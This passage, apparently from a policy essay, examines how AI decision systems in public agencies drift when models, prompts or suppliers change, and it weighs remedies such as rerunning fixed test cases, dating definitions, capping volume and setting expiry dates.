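A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess after the rewordings, though it still changed 59 percent of its verdicts when the policy became lenient. Better models may therefore reduce accidental changes, but deliberate edits will still have large effects. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that the wording of instructions affected how models applied rules, but that their judgements still followed each rule's text and purpose.

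A category can change a lot even when most individual decisions stay the same. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different amounts of the policy of Bluesky, a social media platform. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, yet 95 to 96 percent of individual decisions stayed the same. This is possible because most posts are harmless. If a model flags 80 posts out of 1,000 and then only 40 of them, it has halved the category by changing 4 percent of its decisions.

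In this case, the short definitions produced the wider category, and the detailed ones brought some models closer to human judgements. But writing a rule down does not guarantee that a model will use it. When the researchers asked for the policy passages behind a set of decisions, one model never cited half of the 177 rules.

### When somebody replaces the model

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked twenty models to review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82 percent of one sample good enough to accept. Opus 5.5, released that September, accepted 12 percent with the same prompt. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31 percent of their reviews. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the gap between the two models was 52 points, and no paper did better under the newer model.

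Telling both model versions that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers did not help, and the gap between them was 79 points. They largely agreed on which papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings in one sample, but they set very different thresholds for acceptance.

The newer model seems to accept fewer papers partly because it finds more faults. When Guo had the models score each other's critiques without seeing the papers, the newer critiques alone lowered the share accepted by 35 points. After a neutral rewrite, the newer critiques typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. Another model rated more than 80 percent of the weaknesses in both sets as supported by the papers' text. As with the Korean thyroid scans, better detection left far fewer cases that appeared free of problems.

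Newer models are not always stricter. In every generation, OpenAI's models accepted between 0 and 29 percent of the papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that updates made some models harsher at marking essays and others more lenient, even within one product family. The models' overall agreement measure usually changed along with their strictness, though the researchers had expected it to hold steady, so an ordinary quality check would have had a good chance of detecting the change.

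An agency that rents a model may not know when to check it for changes. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers can change how they run a model, or put a different model behind the same name, and their terms of service let them decide this alone. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small trial in which a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found undocumented changes, but could not establish whether the companies had intended them.

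Changing an AI system's supplier can affect its decisions as much as an update. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared how language models and caseworkers rank households for help. Some models tended to rank the most vulnerable households higher, while others tended to put those with the best expected outcomes higher. An agency that switched between these models could change who gets help first without editing its policy.

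### Which definition should the system follow?

One answer is that an AI system should follow the institution's current definition. Legislatures and courts have the authority to change rules, and a system that kept applying an old rule would in effect overrule them. When the Dutch Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the childcare benefit law, a system that followed this principle would have stopped demanding full repayment over small gaps.

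The objection is that an institution's current definition may be just its current habit. A system that learned the "current" meaning of overpayment from Robodebt's officials would have broken the law as they did. Kolt also warns that if AI agents help to write and interpret the law, they will shape the rules that are supposed to govern them.

The opposite answer is to keep the definition that the overseers approved when the system started. They weighed the benefits and harms for particular kinds of case, and may never have agreed to the same treatment for anyone else. A fixed definition gives auditors something to measure against, but it can also preserve old mistakes. A Dutch system with a fixed definition would have gone on ruining families after the court had changed its mind. Somebody would also have to interpret the definition in unforeseen cases, such as that of the daughter who is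 away nursing her mother.

A compromise is to follow the current definition until the set of cases it covers has changed by more than a fixed amount, and then have the approving body decide. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent change in the number of test claims flagged. The rise from 60 to 110 is 83 percent, so the agency would have to consult the approving body, but a rise from 60 to 63 would not need a decision. The approving body would then spend time only on changes that affect many people.

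Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, and an agency could exceed it gradually. If each year's version flags 8 percent more claims than the last, no single change breaks the limit, but the number doubles in nine years. The agency should therefore compare every version with the one its overseers approved. It should also count the claims that enter and leave the category separately, so they don't cancel out. Overseers might still approve everything, as the US government did with nearly all nominations to its terrorism watchlist.

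For systems that punish people, the compromise seems the best of these answers, with two conditions. Newly affected people should keep their old treatment until the overseers decide, because otherwise the overseers will have little reason to hurry. Court rulings that protect people should take effect immediately, however many cases they change. A system that only offers help can follow the current definition more freely, because its mistakes mostly harm the agency.

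### Courts that tighten the rules

American courts may already do something similar with police powers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures", and its wording has not changed since 1791. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that the Supreme Court adjusts what the ban covers to keep the balance of power between police and public roughly constant. In his account, the Court tends to tighten the rules on police when technology makes evidence much easier to get, and to loosen them when technology helps criminals hide evidence.

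For example, police can watch a house from the street without a warrant, but they need one to measure its heat with a thermal camera. They can search a car without a warrant, which Kerr explains partly by how cars helped criminals. Carpenter v. United States (2018) also fits his theory. The Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. Gathering that information would once have required a team of officers to follow the person.

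If Kerr is right, the same rule gives the police more power when searching becomes easier, so somebody has to make the rule stricter to keep the balance where it was. In the housing office, this could mean requiring better evidence for each notice once notices take almost no effort to issue.

Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, doubts that courts behave this way. He points out that the theory does not fix the starting point for the comparison. In the thermal camera case, a judge who began with colonial America might have allowed the camera, since anyone in the street could then see from the smoke which houses had fires burning. He also cites decisions that let police obtain phone and bank records with few limits, although earlier police had no comparable records. He calls the theory "originalism in disguise", meaning it ties modern privacy to the practices of the distant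 past even though people's values have changed.

Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that his theory is about maintaining the status quo and is not originalism. Another critic, the lawyer Scott Greenfield, objected that a handful of judges decide where the balance lies. He also argued, in a passage quoted in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article* (2011) on Josh Blackman's blog, that the balance should be between police and citizens, because courts rarely hear from innocent people the police have searched.

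The objection about starting points is less serious for a new AI system than for the Constitution, whose interpreters have to guess what people thought in 1791. An agency can record what the system did on the day its overseers approved it.

Timing is a bigger problem. Kerr thinks courts should generally wait until a technology has settled, because early rulings are likely to be wrong. As an alternative, he considers a rule that applies only for a limited time. Guo notes that Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so a court that waited for AI models to settle might never rule. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal ruled on facial recognition while South Wales Police were still trying it out. Temporary rules look more useful for AI than they did for thermal cameras.

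### Ways to detect or limit the change

Rerunning a fixed set of cases is the most direct check. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases whose outcome differs between one version of a system and the next. In the invented fraud agency, 50 of the 1,000 outcomes changed, or 5 percent. The agency should also report that the number of flags rose by 83 percent, because the 5 percent figure alone makes the change sound small. *RADE* also recommends adding fresh cases, because an old test set cannot contain kinds of claim that did not exist when the agency chose it.

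A test of this kind will miss changes in what happens after a flag. *Auditing a Moving Target* gives an example from ride-sharing. Earlier studies had documented discrimination when drivers accepted requests. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about passengers, researchers no longer found it at that stage, but they did find it later, when drivers cancelled. To catch such changes, the fraud agency would need to follow some flagged people for a few months and record what it did to them.

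Government statisticians have for decades applied old and new rules to the same cases to measure the effect of a change. When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, they coded the deaths of 1996 under both sets of rules. The new rules attributed about 30 percent fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia, so statisticians could tell how much of the apparent fall in later figures came from the change of rules. Software companies also routinely rerun old tests before an update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) argues that regulated products need such tests throughout their lives, because a new model can change how they behave even if nobody edits their code.

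Dating a definition takes little effort, and legislatures already do it. An agency should record the date of each rule along with the threshold, the prompt and the model version, so that a claimant who appeals can find out what applied to her. Guo argues that the threshold should also be rechecked against human decisions whenever the model changes. The agency should keep this record out of the prompt, because Weng and colleagues found that adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to a policy changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Dates also help little if the rule itself is secret, as the risk calculations in the Dutch SyRI system were.

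A cap on volume directly limits how an agency uses added capacity. In 2022 Congress promised the US tax authority about $80 billion over ten years. The treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, told it not to use the money to audit a larger share of households earning under $400,000 than in the past. Congress later took back much of the money, so the cap was never fully tested. A cap protects people best when the agency starts with the cases that have the strongest evidence. If managers treat the cap as a target, staff may fill it with weak cases in a quiet year, as an Israeli officer said happened when his superiors wanted more names.

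Expiry dates have a longer record. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave the US government new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of those permanent. One of the two that stayed temporary let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that this could cover the phone records of almost everyone in the country. Congress renewed the power several times while most of the public did not know how far it reached. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the next expiry date forced Congress to vote, and in 2015 it ended the bulk collection. An expiry date is therefore most useful if the agency must first publish which cases the system now covers.

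Making an agency pay for its errors would raise its break-even threshold, as it did for the housing office. The settlements over Robodebt and MiDAS made governments pay, but they came years too late to affect the original decisions.

The American food assistance programme makes states pay more regularly, though for a different kind of error. The federal government checks a sample of cases and can fine states that too often pay households the wrong amount. It also checks whether states wrongly refuse people or cut them off, but does not fine states for these errors. This gives a state good reason to demand another document when it doubts an applicant's eligibility, and little reason to worry if the applicant gives up. A fraud agency would instead need to be charged for each person it wrongly accused. Somebody independent would have to reinvestigate a random sample of cases to find those people,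 since many would never appeal.
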